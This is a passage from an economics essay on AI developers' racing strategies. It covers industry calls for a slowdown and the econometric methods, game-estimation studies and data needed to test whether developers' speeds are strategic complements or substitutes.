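The calls to slow down in September 2026 are even harder to interpret, because Anthropic and OpenAI were under the same pressure when their leaders backed a slowdown. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that Amodei made his appeal a few days after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

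Even sincere support for a joint slowdown wouldn't reveal the slope, because developers can favour a common limit whether they would follow a rival that slowed alone or take advantage of it. In both the substitutes game and the complements game above, each developer earns more if both slow from 4 to 3.

In an open letter that went further than the executives' statements, more than 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits. China called the campaign a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. A developer that regards a rival's restraint as a trick has little reason to copy it, so American and Chinese companies could respond differently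 to the same slowdown.

### Why moving together can look like imitation

Data on developers' actual speeds would be better evidence than their statements, but a simple correlation between those speeds would not show how developers respond to each other. In the earlier substitutes game, if cheaper chips raise the value of progress from 12 to 15 for both developers, both speed up from 4 to 5. Someone who saw only the speeds would wrongly conclude that the developers were copying each other.

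If only A gets the cheaper chips, A speeds up to 6 and B slows to 3. Dividing B's change by A's gives −1/2, the true slope of B's reply. Over many periods, with both shared and separate changes in the value of progress, the two speeds will tend to rise and fall together if the variance of the shared changes is more than four times that of each developer's separate changes, even though each developer responds to a faster rival by slowing down.

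Knowing that company A moved before company B doesn't show that B responded to A. If A's supplier delivers cheaper chips in March and B's delivers them in June, B will seem to follow A even if both are responding only to the cheaper chips.

Economists therefore look for events that affect one firm's rivals but not the firm itself. Amiti, Itskhoki and Konings (2019) did this for Belgian manufacturers in *International Shocks, Variable Markups, and Domestic Prices*, using changes in competitors' costs. They found that a typical firm raised its price by about 0.4 percent when its competitors raised theirs by 1 percent, so prices were strategic complements. Large firms raised their prices by about 0.5 percent, while small firms hardly responded. An estimate for the typical AI developer could likewise be wrong for the leader.

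### Tests that allow for several equilibria

Races with the same chips, prizes and developers can also settle in different equilibria. An economist who doesn't know which equilibrium the developers will reach can't predict a single outcome to compare with the data.

Aradillas-López and Gandhi (2016), in *Estimation of Games with Ordered Actions*, use these differences as evidence. Suppose many separate races take place under the same observed conditions. Each developer also has private circumstances, such as the health of its current project, that its rival can't see and that are unrelated to the rival's own. If all the races were in the same equilibrium, the two developers' speeds would be uncorrelated. If the races are in different equilibria, the sign of the correlation shows whether speeds are complements or substitutes. It is positive in the earlier two-speed race, where both developers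 go slowly or both go fast, and negative in the game where one developer races at 24 and the other stays out.

The method doesn't require a theory of how developers reach an equilibrium, but the economist has to observe everything that affects both of them. An unobserved fall in chip prices would again look like complementarity. If there is only one equilibrium, the correlation is zero whatever the slope, so the test can't detect complementarity.

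In *An Ordinal Approach to the Empirical Analysis of Games with Monotone Best Responses*, Lazzati, Quah and Shirai allow rivals' hidden circumstances to be related, as long as the mix of circumstances doesn't change with the condition being studied. They ask whether any population of players with monotone replies could have produced the observed choices, whichever equilibria those players were in.

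Data could contradict the assumption that speeds are complements. Suppose chips are expensive for A in some races and cheap in others, for reasons unrelated to anything else, and cheap chips make speed more attractive to A. In 40 percent of the races with expensive chips, A goes fast while B goes slowly. If speeds are complements, an A that goes fast in those races would also go fast with cheap chips, whatever B did. A must therefore go fast in at least 40 percent of the races with cheap chips. If A does so in only 30 percent, no mix of equilibria in the model can explain the data. Speeds may not be complements, or the developers may not be playing an equilibrium at all.

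Another strategy is to find conditions so extreme that A's choice is certain, such as a court order that stops one developer. That leaves only B's reply to explain. Kline (2016), in *The Empirical Content of Games with Bounded Regressors*, studies what economists can learn from games when their data lack such extremes.

### The data that a test on AI developers would need

A test would need a regular measure of each developer's speed, such as the share of computing power that goes to capability research each month. Release dates are a poor substitute because a company can race internally while it delays a launch. The test would also need to record when each developer learned of its rivals' progress, since a developer can't respond to progress it doesn't know about. Outside evaluators who work inside several companies could collect this data confidentially.

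The small number of races is a harder problem. The Belgian study covered many firms in many industries, whereas only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, all in one race. Researchers could treat coding tools, video generation and other products as separate races. But a company that moves chips between products links those races, so they would provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated races.

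The most useful events to study would change only one developer's speed, such as a fire at a data centre, a delayed power connection or a collapsed funding round. Even these can affect rivals directly. If developer A cancels a large order of chips, rival B may be able to buy them sooner or at a lower price. B would then speed up as A slowed down, which would look like strategic substitutes even if B paid no attention to A's speed. Researchers would have to separate B's response to A's speed from its response to the extra chips, for instance by studying events that leave A's chips idle instead of releasing them to the market.
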